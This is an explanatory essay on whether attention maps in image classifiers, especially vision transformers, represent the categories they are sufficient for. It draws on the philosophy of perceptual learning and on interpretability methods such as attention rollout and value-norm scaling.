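# Whether attention patterns in vision models represent the categories they are sufficient for

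## What an attention pattern is and what is claimed for it

An attention pattern is the full set of weights that determine how much a neural network draws on each part or feature of its input. Researchers in image recognition often display these weights as a heat map over the photograph, called an attention map, and interpret the bright areas as the network's reasons for its answer. Suppose a network labels a photograph "wren", and the map is brightest on the bird's bill. The map alone doesn't establish that the network identified the wren by its bill, or that high weight on the bill is how the network represents wrens, though both conclusions are easy to draw. The evidence needed for each depends on where in the network the weights are and what they multiply.

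### From pixels to a label

An image classifier uses an image's pixels to compute a score for every class on a fixed list, then labels the image with the highest-scoring class. *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* (Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design as two stages. First, a feature extractor converts the image into a coarse grid with a list of numbers at every position. The network then condenses the grid into a single vector. To score a class, it multiplies this vector entry by entry with a vector learned for that class and adds up the products.

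In a convolutional network, the extractor slides small learned filters across the image. One filter's responses over the whole grid make up a feature channel, which records how strongly one visual property appears at each position. Early layers mostly respond to colours and simple shapes, while later layers respond to more complex features, which might include a thin, slightly curved bill.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches of 16 by 16, gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" size) and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also includes a 197th vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. All 197 vectors pass through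 a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model. Each layer has an attention step, in which the vectors exchange information, and a small feed-forward network that processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes its class scores from the class token alone.

Information about the bill can contribute to the answer "wren" only if it reaches the class token, and attention is the only way it can get there. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that every other operation in the architecture works on one position at a time. That is a good reason to treat attention as a clue to what the network does, but the information may travel indirectly, from the bill to a neighbouring patch in one layer and from there to the class token in a later one.

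### Weights and values

The attention step follows a formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for machine translation:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network multiplies each of the 197 vectors by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables. To update the class token, the network computes the dot product of the class token's query with the key of every patch and with the class token's own key. A higher dot product means a better match. The network divides the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep them from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax then turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, so more weight on the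 bill leaves less for everything else. The class token receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The weights determine where information comes from, and the values determine what that information is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in a photograph of a wren the class token gives weight 0.7 to the bill, 0.2 to the wing and 0.1 to a twig. If comparing the value vectors with the learned vector for "wren" yields 2 for the bill, 1 for the wing and 0 for the twig, the wren score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.6. For a photograph of a robin in the same pose, the weights might be exactly the same while the values yield −1, 0.5 and 0, which gives a wren score of −0.6. The attention maps would then be identical even though the scores differ, because the difference between the birds is entirely in the values.

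A real model repeats this computation many times. Each layer has several heads, which run it in parallel, each with its own matrices and hence its own pattern. The Base model has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, and every head produces a table of 197 by 197 weights, or about 5.6 million weights per photograph across all heads. The map with the bright bill shows 196 of these weights, or an average over a larger number. Not all heads respond to what is in the picture. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report some heads in which each patch attends to itself whatever the image, and others that concentrate on patches containing the target object.

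### Weights on features

A second kind of attention pattern, the feature weighting, gives weights to features regardless of where they appear in the image. For example, the learned vector for "wren" in an ordinary convolutional classifier might have a large weight for the channel that responds to thin bills and a weight near zero for the channel that responds to bright blue. Other networks strengthen or weaken whole channels to suit the task. Similarly, psychologists' models of human category learning often have a weight for each dimension, such as size, colour or shape, which grows as the learner discovers that the dimension separates the categories.

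"High weight on the bill" means different things for a feature weighting and for attention between patches. In a feature weighting, it means that a property of bills counts for a lot in the comparison, wherever the bill is in the picture. In attention between patches, it means that a lot of information flows from the bill's location, but that information could concern the bill's shape, its colour or the leaves behind it. Paul and colleagues draw a related distinction when they split a bird's attributes into a part, such as the wing, and a property, such as the pattern on it. Nearly all bird species share the same parts, so a map that picks out a part does not by itself identify what distinguishes the species.

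### Two claims

Published readings of attention maps range from cautious to very confident. Vaswani and colleagues suggested only that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification", which describes the regions but not quite the model's reasons. *TransFG* (2021), which presents a vision transformer for distinguishing similar species or car models, goes further by treating the brightness of a region in an attention map as its importance. Its maps cover the heads, wings and tails of birds. *Where is the Model Looking At?* (2020) gives the throat, underparts and bill as the reason for the label "Common Yellowthroat" and illustrates this with attention maps. According to *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (2021), one model mistook a Caspian Tern for an Elegant Tern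 because it attended to the feet instead of the beak.

Statements like the last two are causal claims about the *basis of the classification*, meaning the information and processing that produced this answer for this photograph. If the bill was the basis, then changing what the network gets from the bill should, other things equal, change the answer.

The claim that the pattern *represents the category* is different, because it concerns how a pattern relates to a kind of thing, such as wrens in general, across many photographs. In a figure from Paul and colleagues' paper, each of eight heads attends to its own part of the Painted Bunting, and that part stays the same from one photograph to the next, except in a photograph that the model misclassifies. This stability makes the pattern look like the model's representation of the species. Theories of representation differ on what more is required,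 but a pattern that is the same for wrens and robins can hardly represent wrens in particular.

Each claim can be true without the other. In the robin example, the bill may well be the basis of both answers even though the pattern does not distinguish the two birds. This is probably common. Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025) observe in *PROMPT-CAM* that the class token's maps often mark the same body parts (heads, wings, tails) across bird species.

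The opposite case, a pattern that goes with the category and does no work, is also possible, and Chowdhury and colleagues supply the algebra for it. Strip a transformer down to a single attention step with one head. The score of class $c$ is then

$$s_c = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(w_c \cdot v_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on patch $j$, $v_j$ is that patch's value vector and $w_c$ is the learned vector for the class. Suppose the network has spread the same summary of the whole image over all patches, so that every $v_j$ equals the same vector $v$. Since the weights add up to 1, the score is $w_c \cdot v$ whatever the weights are. The map could be brightest on the bill for every wren and on the tail for every robin, and moving all the weight to the twig would change nothing. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a "detour". They show that it is open to a conventional classifier, which is less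 than showing that any given classifier takes it.

Their own model and the earlier one by Paul and colleagues are designed to close the detour. Each class has its own query, and so its own attention weights, but all classes share a single scoring vector $w$. The score for class $c$ is $\sum_j \alpha^c_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$, so two classes with the same weights get the same score. A correct answer therefore requires weights that differ between classes, and Paul and colleagues conclude that these weights are a faithful interpretation of the prediction. The argument is sound for the stripped-down model but weaker for the full one, because the derivation leaves out the connections that carry a class's own vector past the attention step and into the feed-forward network. With those connections, the network can combine the class's vector with a summary shared by all classes, so two classes with identical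 weights can get different scores.

The restriction also lowers accuracy. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, the model of Chowdhury and colleagues reached 71.9%, against 78.6% for an ordinary linear classifier on top of the same pre-trained network. In several of the photographs that only the ordinary classifier got right, the telltale trait, such as a grosbeak's red breast, was barely visible. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute its success on those photographs to body shape and background. If they are right, an ordinary classifier sometimes relies on evidence that a map of the telltale traits would not show.

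### Three senses of "sufficient"

Much of the evidence offered for either claim is evidence that attention is *sufficient* for something. The word covers at least three different findings.

- **Decoding.** A separate classifier, given only the attention weights of the trained network and neither the image nor the values, can predict the category. In the example, someone could tell from the weights alone that the photograph shows a wren.
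- **Sufficient region.** The part of the image with high attention is enough for the network to keep its answer. Replace everything except the bill with grey, and the network still answers "wren" with a confidence above some set level.
- **Attention transfer.** A new network that must use or imitate the trained network's attention patterns can learn the task, although it inherits nothing else.

Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report a result close to the sufficient-region sense in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*. They used DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, and uncovered photographs window by window in order of its attention. Uncovering less than half of the pixels recovered most of the full-image accuracy, but full accuracy returned only when nearly the whole image was visible. A convolutional classifier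 given only one small crop also did better when DINO's attention selected the crop than when it came from the centre or a random place. The attention therefore found informative places, but a place can be informative for a network that had no part in choosing it. Even if a bird's bill is enough for a network to classify it, the network may have relied on the barred wings when shown the whole bird.

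The main result on attention transfer comes from Li and colleagues. They trained a "teacher" network only to reconstruct photographs, without any labels. A "student" network started from random weights, used the teacher's attention maps for every image, and learned everything else from labelled examples. The student reached 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, compared with 83.0% for a network trained from scratch and 85.7% for the teacher after further training on the labels. The attention maps were "sufficient" in the sense that they could replace most of what the teacher's earlier training contributed. The student still needed the images and the labels, and it had to learn its own values.

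None of these findings guarantees another, as the wren example shows. Suppose the bill alone is enough for the answer "wren", but the network puts its highest weight on the bill of every bird, and the weights vary only with the bird's pose. Then the bill is sufficient, but the species can't be decoded from the weights. Or suppose wrens get a characteristic division of weight, mostly on the bill with a little on the cocked tail. A decoder could then easily identify wrens from the weights. Yet the bill alone might get the answer "treecreeper", another small brown bird with a thin curved bill, because the network needs the tail to distinguish the two.

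Successful transfer doesn't imply that a decoder can identify the category from the attention pattern, or that the most attended region is sufficient for classification. The teacher's heads might link bill to wing and wing to tail in the same way for all birds. This pattern would still help a student, which can learn from labelled examples what wren bills and wren tails look like, but a decoder couldn't use it to tell wrens from robins. The bill might also fail as a sufficient region in the same teacher. If earlier layers have already moved information about the wings into the bill patch, the final map is brightest on the bill, but a crop of the bill leaves out the wing information that made the patch useful.

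Evidence from real networks counts against inferring successful transfer from decoding or from a sufficient region. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformer. With four of the families, the student ended up worse than a network trained from scratch. When they gave the student the architectural components that its teacher had and it lacked, with random starting weights, transfer became helpful for all four. The teachers had not changed, so a decoder could have read the same information from a teacher's attention weights on the wren photograph before and after, and the teacher would have given the same answer from the bill alone. How accurately a teacher's maps located the object did not predict successful transfer either.

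## What it would take for an attention pattern to represent a category

Philosophers of perception have argued for about twenty years over what changes when a person learns to recognise a kind of thing. Some hold that the person comes to see the kind itself, so that vision starts to represent a tree as a pine. Others hold that the person only learns to attend differently to colours, shapes and textures, and that vision represents nothing beyond these. On the second view, a pattern of attention can be enough for recognition even if perception doesn't represent the category. We would have to rule out the same possibility in a network before concluding that its attention pattern represents wrens.

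### The pine trees

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Susanna Siegel, and Connolly, in *Perceptual Learning and the Contents of Perception*, sets it out in detail. Someone who has never seen a pine takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed grove. Another person points out which trees are pines. After some weeks the pines stand out at a glance, and seeing them has become a different experience. Siegel calls the visual experience before learning E1 and the one after learning E2. Her argument has four premises:

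0. The person's overall experience feels different after learning.
1. If it does, then E1 and E2, the visual parts of the experience, feel different.
2. If E1 and E2 feel different, they differ in content, meaning in what they represent.
3. If they differ in content, they differ over high-level kinds, such as being a pine tree.

It follows that visual experience can represent something as a pine tree. Each conditional premise rules out a rival explanation. Premise 1, for example, rules out a mere feeling of familiarity, which Siegel doesn't count as sensory. Premise 3 rules out a change that concerns only colours and shapes.

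Richard Price replied in 2009 that this last exclusion is unjustified. Someone who has learned to recognise pines starts to attend to whatever distinguishes them from other trees, such as the colour or thickness of their bark. The pines could then look different because their bark has become prominent, so the experience need not represent the property of being a pine tree.

Connolly accepts most of this but thinks the shift of attention comes before recognition and makes it possible. He takes the mechanism from the psychologists Goldstone, Landy and Brunel, who call it "blind flailing" after the way infants learn to control their arms. An infant's movements are random at first, and those that bring the hand where the infant wants it become more frequent. Similarly, a person looking at wrens sometimes attends to the tail and sometimes to the plumage. If attending to the plumage makes wrens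 easier to tell from other birds, the person comes to attend to it more and to other features less.

Learners usually don't notice this happening. Chicken sexers, who sort day-old chicks into males and females, estimate that they need about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the way they allocate attention fully explains the skill, even though they are unaware of allocating it that way. Connolly thinks the pine case fits the same model, since the learner gets little instruction, takes weeks, and notices that the trees look different without knowing why. The argument rests on the similarity between the two cases, because nobody has tracked a novice's attention while they learn to recognize pines.

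The order matters because a beginner could find the right pattern once by luck, just as someone who has never had a tennis lesson might hit one good backhand. The beginner would see the wren as an expert does but would still be unable to recognise wrens. Connolly concludes that the high-level property does not explain the new look. That seems too quick, because Siegel's defenders could accept the example and reply that perception began to represent wrens when the new look appeared, and that the ability to recognise them followed.

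### Detectors and stretched dimensions

Madeleine Ransom agrees that learning changes attention but thinks it also changes what experience represents. In *Attentional Weighting in Perceptual Learning* (2020), she grants that the findings seem to favour a simpler story, in which experts only direct their attention better and then categorise in thought. She argues instead that shifts of attention are an integral part of the process by which experts come to represent high-level properties in experience. According to French and Brogaard's summary in *The Roles of Representation in Visual Perception*, her 2024 chapter proposes that perception may also develop "perceptual category detectors" as an expert learns the subtle marks of a category. When such a detector responds to a bird as a wren, the experience represents the bird as a wren.

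The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) describes a known mechanism of roughly this sort, "stimulus imprinting", in which repeated exposure leads the perceptual system to build specialised detectors for whole stimuli or parts of them. For instance, some cells in the inferior temporal cortex respond more strongly to particular familiar faces. A detector for one face is very different from a detector for a kind, so the mechanism makes Ransom's proposal plausible but doesn't confirm it.

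Even if Ransom is right, the detector represents the wren, and attention helps the detector to develop. On Connolly's account, nothing in perception needs to represent the wren. Neither side in the dispute about human perception holds that the attention pattern itself represents the category, which is what people claim about networks.

Ransom also co-wrote *Thinking mechanistically about perceptual learning* (2025). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, philosophers have usually classified mental states by their function or meaning, but understanding perceptual learning requires attending to the structure of the representations behind a learned ability. In *Perceptual Learning, Categorical Perception, and Cognitive Permeation*, Burnston describes one such structure, which psychologists call a "morphspace". Each learned category has a space whose dimensions are the ways its members differ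 from other things, and learning stretches the dimensions that matter.

The evidence comes from training experiments. In 1994 Robert Goldstone taught people to sort squares that varied in brightness and size, telling them after each answer whether it was right. When only brightness mattered, they became more sensitive to differences in brightness and less to differences in size. He repeated the experiment with brightness and saturation, which people ordinarily cannot attend to separately. After training they began to separate the two, though the effect was smaller.

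Other experimenters blended four faces into a grid of intermediate faces and drew an arbitrary line through the grid to make two categories. People learned the dimension that separated the categories, which helped them with new faces that differed along the same dimension. They explained the categories much less precisely than they told them apart. One explanation was that the faces in category A "were happier".

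In a third study, by Jonathan Folstein and colleagues, people looked at cartoon creatures and judged only how well each was centred on the screen. Certain wings tended to go with certain heads. When the same people later had to learn categories, they learned faster if the categories followed those correlations. The centring task was meant to keep them from forming beliefs about categories, so what they learned during it was probably perceptual.

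These results count against the simplest version of the attention reply. People can't shift attention to a dimension they do not yet perceive separately, so some learning must create new dimensions. But a stretched dimension is not a category, and the same stretched dimension may serve several categories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Burnston's article among works that use perceptual learning to support the view that people perceive high-level properties, but in the article Burnston says he remains neutral on that view.

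### What carries over to networks

Much of this dispute is about conscious experience and has no clear counterpart in an image classifier. Premises 0 and 1 concern how seeing a pine feels. A classifier doesn't report how a wren looks to it, and a researcher can study its weights and values without deciding whether it has experiences. Fred Dretske's "Goldilocks test", which French and Brogaard describe, also concerns experience. It counts something as part of visual experience only if it would be visible in a painting of how things appear.

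The boundary between perception and thought doesn't carry over to classifiers either. For people, it matters whether the category "wren" is represented in vision or only in a later judgement. A classifier has a sequence of layers, and its last step produces a score for "wren". It is an open question which earlier states, if any, also represent the category. Researchers can examine those states directly, whereas Siegel had to infer the contents of experience from a change in how trees look.

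The disagreement between Price and Connolly about order does apply to vision transformers, where it becomes quite precise. The class token's attention weights in each layer depend on its query, which the network computes from the information the token has gathered so far. In the first layer, the class token is the same for every image, and so is its query, so the first pattern can't result from recognising a wren. By the eleventh layer, the class token may already contain plenty of evidence that the bird is a wren, and the pattern may be brightest on the bill for that reason. A late attention map that clearly distinguishes wrens from robins might therefore result from the classification and contribute little to it.

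The contrast between shifting attention and building detectors also applies to vision models. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most computational models of perceptual learning are neural networks, and some of those that learn from feedback reweight existing components while others create new ones. A vision transformer trained from scratch does both at once, since training changes the queries and keys that determine the attention pattern as well as everything that computes the values. Its success at classifying wrens therefore doesn't show which of the two was responsible for that success.

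### Information, use and error

Criteria that do not depend on experience help in deciding whether a state inside a network represents a property. Harding proposed three for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates and discusses them. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding wrote about patterns of activation, but the criteria apply just as well to attention weights.

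**Information.** If $A$ is the attention pattern, then at a minimum

$$P(A \mid \text{wren}) \neq P(A \mid \text{not wren})$$

For attention patterns to indicate that a bird is a wren, some patterns must be more or less common for wrens than for other birds. A pattern that wrens and robins share fails this test. The learned vector for "wren" in an ordinary convolutional classifier also fails, because it's the same whatever photograph the network receives and so can't indicate that the bird in a particular photograph is a wren. It might represent what wrens are like, as an entry in a field guide does, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

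Carrying information about a category is a very weak requirement for representing it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who compare notions of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science in *Use and usability*, point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents excitement. A state would also represent many things at once, since a pattern that tends to occur with wrens will also tend to occur with thin bills, brown plumage and perhaps undergrowth.

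**Use.** A system can contain relevant information that is easy to extract but has no effect on what the system does. Baker and colleagues therefore say that decoding can show only that information is potentially usable.

This criterion is easy to misapply to attention. The network nearly always uses the attention weights, because it multiplies the values by them, but it can do so without using the information they carry about the category. In the wren and robin example, the same weight on the bill raised the wren score for one bird and lowered it for the other. The weight had a large effect both times, but it only determined how much the bill's content counted and never served as evidence for a wren.

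*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations, which can be false, from information, which is always true of its source. A warm rock and a thermometer both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer can be wrong, because it has the function of representing temperature.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the point with electrical outlets that look like faces. Suppose a brain region responds to these outlets exactly as it does to faces. If carrying information is all that matters, the region correctly represents "face or outlet", but if its function is to find people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. Likewise, if an attention pattern typical of wrens also appears for a treecreeper, it is an error only if the pattern's function is to indicate wrens.

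The third criterion, misrepresentation, is disputed. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, a reason Nicholas Shea had given in 2018. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone, so criteria for diagnosing representation can leave misrepresentation out. That may be right in general, but the criterion is worth keeping for attention patterns because it distinguishes an unhelpful pattern from a false one. The model discussed earlier mistook a Caspian Tern for an Elegant Tern, supposedly because it attended to the feet instead of the beak. Attending to the feet may be unhelpful, but it isn't false. A misrepresentation would require more, for example that the pattern was the one typical of Elegant Terns and that it caused the wrong answer.

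### Sensitivity without a label

A network can also be sensitive to a category without containing any state that stands for it. Westfall and Green, in *Perceptual Abstraction*, draw this distinction for human perception. In *explicit abstraction*, perception forms a category label, which is a representation, or a separable part of one, that represents the category and nothing more specific. The word "red" in "the red house" is such a label, but a colour photograph of the house contains none, because whatever in it encodes red also encodes the exact shade. In *implicit abstraction*, perception represents only specific properties but organises them so that a later process can easily derive the category.

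Stretched dimensions are one of Westfall and Green's examples of implicit abstraction. Another is an imaginary code in which every shade of red is a symmetrical string of digits, such as 110011, and every shade of purple is a repeating one, such as 101010. A later process could sort the reds from the purples by the form of the string, although no string means just "red". Westfall and Green doubt that implicit abstraction is a way of representing the category, because calling it that adds nothing to the explanation. They compare it with the visual system's tendency to interpret shading as if light came from above. The system may do this without any internal state that represents where the light is. They don't insist on this, though, and don't object to calling implicit abstraction "implicit representation".

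By this standard, most attention patterns represent a category at best implicitly. The weights on 196 patches also depend on where the bird is and which way it faces, so the pattern changes if the wren moves a few patches to the left. A decoder may still be able to recover the species from the weights, but that doesn't make the pattern a label for it. Westfall and Green make a similar point about a thermometer that reads 75 degrees. The reading carries the information that the temperature is between 70 and 80, and also that it is between 61 and 93, but it doesn't single out either range. An attention pattern could be a label in special cases, for instance if a head put all its weight on the class token if and only if the bird was a wren, whatever its pose.

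Westfall and Green propose a "Dissimilarity Test" for explicit abstraction. A category passes if some process treats its members alike even when they look less alike than members of different categories. They know of no persuasive evidence that colour categories pass, but think that some abstract shape categories do. For example, a solid disc looks more like a ring than like a solid square. But in one experiment, a figure vanished and two others appeared on either side of where it had been. More than 80% of the time, people saw the original turn into the figure with the same number of holes, even when that meant a disc became a square.

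The test could be adapted to a network using images of a wren seen from the front, a wren seen from behind, and a treecreeper in the same pose as the first wren. If features from earlier layers make the first wren more similar to the treecreeper than to the other wren, but a head produces similar patterns for the two wrens and a different one for the treecreeper, then similarity in those features doesn't explain the head's pattern. Something in the network is probably responding to the category as such. It might be the class token's query, in which case the pattern is an effect of a label formed earlier. Failing the test would show less than passing it, because Westfall and Green regard failure as only weak evidence against explicit abstraction.

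### From "sufficient for" to "represents"

None of the three kinds of sufficiency meets all three criteria. Decoding shows that attention patterns contain information about the category. Finding a sufficient region tells us about part of the image, not about the attention weights used to locate it. Attention transfer shows that the patterns are useful to a different network.

The best argument that an attention pattern represents the category it is sufficient for appeals to selection. Many philosophers hold that a state gets its function from what it was selected for, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Blind flailing selects ways of attending. If one survives because it picks out wrens, it may acquire the function of indicating wrens, and it would then be an error for it to occur in response to a treecreeper. Connolly's own model would then count against his conclusion. The expert's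 pattern would represent wrens, though the lucky beginner's would not yet, since it hasn't been selected. Training a network isn't blind in quite the same way, because the training procedure calculates which small changes would reduce the errors, but patterns still survive because of their effect on classification.

The first of this argument's two weaknesses is that selection may not determine what the function is. French and Brogaard summarise a version of this problem from the philosopher William Fish. Catching flies helped frogs' ancestors survive, but this does not determine whether the frog's visual state represents flies, food or parcels of nutrients. Likewise, a pattern that helps a network classify wrens might have the function of indicating wrens, indicating thin bills, or just collecting information from the place where wrens and similar birds differ.

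The other weakness is that patterns can be sufficient without this kind of selection. DINO and the teacher in the main attention-transfer experiment both learned without labels, so neither network was trained to tell classes apart. Perhaps selection for another task can also produce states with the function of indicating wrens, but the argument as it stands doesn't show that.

The main objection to the inference is that an attention pattern may only *route* information. It brings the content of the bill to the class token, and a later state of the class token represents the wren. Suppose a birdwatcher has learned to point her binoculars at the bill. The direction of the binoculars matters for the identification, and experience has shaped the habit, but it would be odd to say that the direction represents wrens. Now suppose she points them differently at each species, and a friend who can't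 see the bird writes down "wren" whenever they point a certain way. The friend treats the direction as a sign of the species. The equivalent question for a network is whether any part of it uses the attention pattern itself as a sign of the category.

The architecture of a transformer makes that possible but difficult, because attention weights affect later layers only through the weighted sum of the value vectors. If every value vector is the same, as in the "detour", the sum contains no information about the pattern. Now suppose each value vector only marks the part it comes from: (1, 0, 0) for the bill, (0, 1, 0) for the wing and (0, 0, 1) for the twig. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an exact copy of the pattern. A later layer could then use "mostly bill, some wing" as evidence for a wren without receiving any information about what the bill looks like.

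Real value vectors are probably somewhere in between. They can encode position, because every patch includes a position code. But in the Base model each head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so their weighted sum cannot preserve all 197 weights exactly, though it might preserve a rough version of the pattern.

A network can both route information and represent things. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a neural network may contain several kinds of representational state, in several formats, so there is no need to look for a single one. An attention pattern could represent where the bill is while the class token represents what kind of bird it is. Attention heads could also differ from one another.

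If the routing view is right, attention patterns will often be similar across species, the model's answer will depend on what the attended patches contain, and the category will be much easier to decode from the class token after an attention step than from the attention weights. The class token's attention maps often mark the same parts across bird species, which fits this view.

If the pattern represents the category, similar species in the same pose should get different patterns, and imposing the wren pattern on another bird should move the answer towards "wren". With a treecreeper, however, the wren score might rise only because the pattern collects more information from the bird's thin, curved bill. A robin would be a better choice, because its bill lowers the wren score in the example, so the bill's content could not easily explain a rise.

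Misclassified photographs are also useful, because the network's answer doesn't match the bird. Suppose a treecreeper gets the wren pattern and the answer "wren". If correcting the pattern also corrects the answer, the pattern is a good candidate for a misrepresentation, unless the correction works only by bringing in better information from another part of the bird. If the treecreeper gets its usual pattern and the network still answers "wren", the error arose elsewhere. In the Painted Bunting maps, each head attended to its own part of the bird except in a misclassified photograph. This shows that a pattern can change when the answer is wrong, but not whether the change caused the wrong answer or resulted from it.

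## Extracting an attention map from a vision transformer and reading it

To test whether wrens and robins get different attention patterns, a researcher first has to extract the patterns. A Base-size vision transformer produces 144 per photograph, one for each head in each layer. A published attention map usually shows only one picture, so someone has chosen a layer, chosen one head or averaged several, and decided whether to display the weights or something calculated from them. Each choice can move the brightest area from one part of the bird to another, or off the bird.

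### Choosing a layer and a head

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) defines an attention map as the last layer's attention averaged over all its heads, which is a common choice. The last layer seems a natural place to look because it is where information from the patches can last reach the class token. But by then, the eleven earlier layers may have mixed information about the wing or the background into the bill patch.

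*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) tested how well attention weights show which words matter to a small, six-layer language model. The model predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights. In the first layer the rank correlation was 0.69, so the words with high weight were mostly the ones that mattered. It fell to −0.11 in the third layer and was only 0.29 in the last.

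An attention map from an early layer is easier to relate to places in the photograph, but it is less likely to reflect the category because the class token's query still depends little on the image.

Some vision transformers, such as Swin and PVT, have no class token. For these, Baxevanakis and colleagues averaged the attention that each patch receives from all the others. This average differs from class-token attention because a patch can be useful to many other patches without contributing much to the model's output.

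Heads within a layer can differ as much as layers do. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plotted the queries and keys of many images together to see what each head responds to. In a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, one head linked patches of similar brightness, another linked patches of similar hue, and a third grouped stripes by their angle and spacing. Four heads in the first two layers linked each patch to its neighbour on the left, right, above or below. If a brown wren sits on a brown twig, a map from the hue head might well cover both, but that would not show that the network uses the twig to identify the wren.

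With 144 maps to choose from, one will probably be brightest on the bill whether or not the bill matters. Anyone who picks a head after looking at the maps can therefore find support for almost any hypothesis. It is safer to choose the head by a rule fixed in advance and then check it on new photographs.

Averaging the maps across heads avoids choosing one, but it can produce a pattern that no single head has. If one head concentrates on the bill and another on the tail, the average shows two moderately bright spots. The average also weights every head equally, including any that contribute almost nothing to the class score.

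### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, is an attempt to trace information from the last layer back to the original patches. It takes account of the *residual connection*, through which each layer adds the result of its attention step to the vector that was already there. If $x_l$ is the table of all vectors at layer $l$ and $W_l$ is the table of attention weights averaged over heads, then, leaving out everything else the layer does,

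$$x_{l+1} = x_l + W_l x_l = (W_l + I)\,x_l$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each position keeping its own content. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again, and multiplying the results for all $L$ layers gives the rollout:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{Rollout} = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The class token's row of the final table is the map.

An example network has two layers and three positions: the class token, the bill patch and the wing patch. In the first layer, the bill patch attends only to the wing, while the wing and the class token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to the bill, so its raw map for that layer has all the weight on the bill. In the rollout, the class token's row is 0.5 for itself, 0.25 for the bill and 0.25 for the wing, because half of what the bill patch held after the first layer came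 from the wing.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. For another language model, which judged whether a text was positive or negative, Abnar and Zuidema used gradients to measure each word's importance, and the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. They also tried *attention flow*, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from each input to the class token. It did about as well as rollout or somewhat better, but it takes far longer to compute.

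The derivation of rollout ignores the value matrices and the feed-forward networks, and it fixes the residual connection's share at one half in every layer, regardless of its true share in the network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only to describe what the rollout matrix encodes, not how the network's internal vectors change.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add two objections to rollout that matter for claims about categories. It gives the same map for every class, so "wren" and "robin" get identical maps, and it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still favours rollout as a close readout of how the network routes information, but agrees that it isn't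 specific to a class. That seems a fair assessment. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published rollout maps, which are evidence about routing and can't show why the model chose one label over another.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer failures, concludes that rollout often gives noisy maps in vision models because it ignores residual connections and non-linear steps. Rollout does ignore non-linear steps, but it uses the identity matrix to represent residual connections.

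### Scaling the weights by what the patches contribute

Suppose the class token gives weight 0.8 to a patch of wing and 0.2 to a patch of bill. Per unit of weight, the wing's value vector adds 0.1 to the wren score and the bill's adds 2.0. The contributions are then

$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.40$$

The wing is four times as bright as the bill in a map of the raw weights, although the bill contributes five times as much to the score. Rollout would not correct this, because it uses the same weights and does not use the values.

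One remedy is to multiply each weight by the length, or *norm*, of the value vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) did this for the language model BERT, after passing each value vector through the head's output matrix. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts a lot of attention on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors behind these high weights were short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out and the model took in little information from the separator. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

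Scaling by the value vector's length measures how much a patch adds to the class token's vector, but not which class's score it raises. A bill that adds 2.0 to the wren score and a bill that subtracts 2.0 may have value vectors of the same length, and a long vector may affect neither the wren score nor the robin score.

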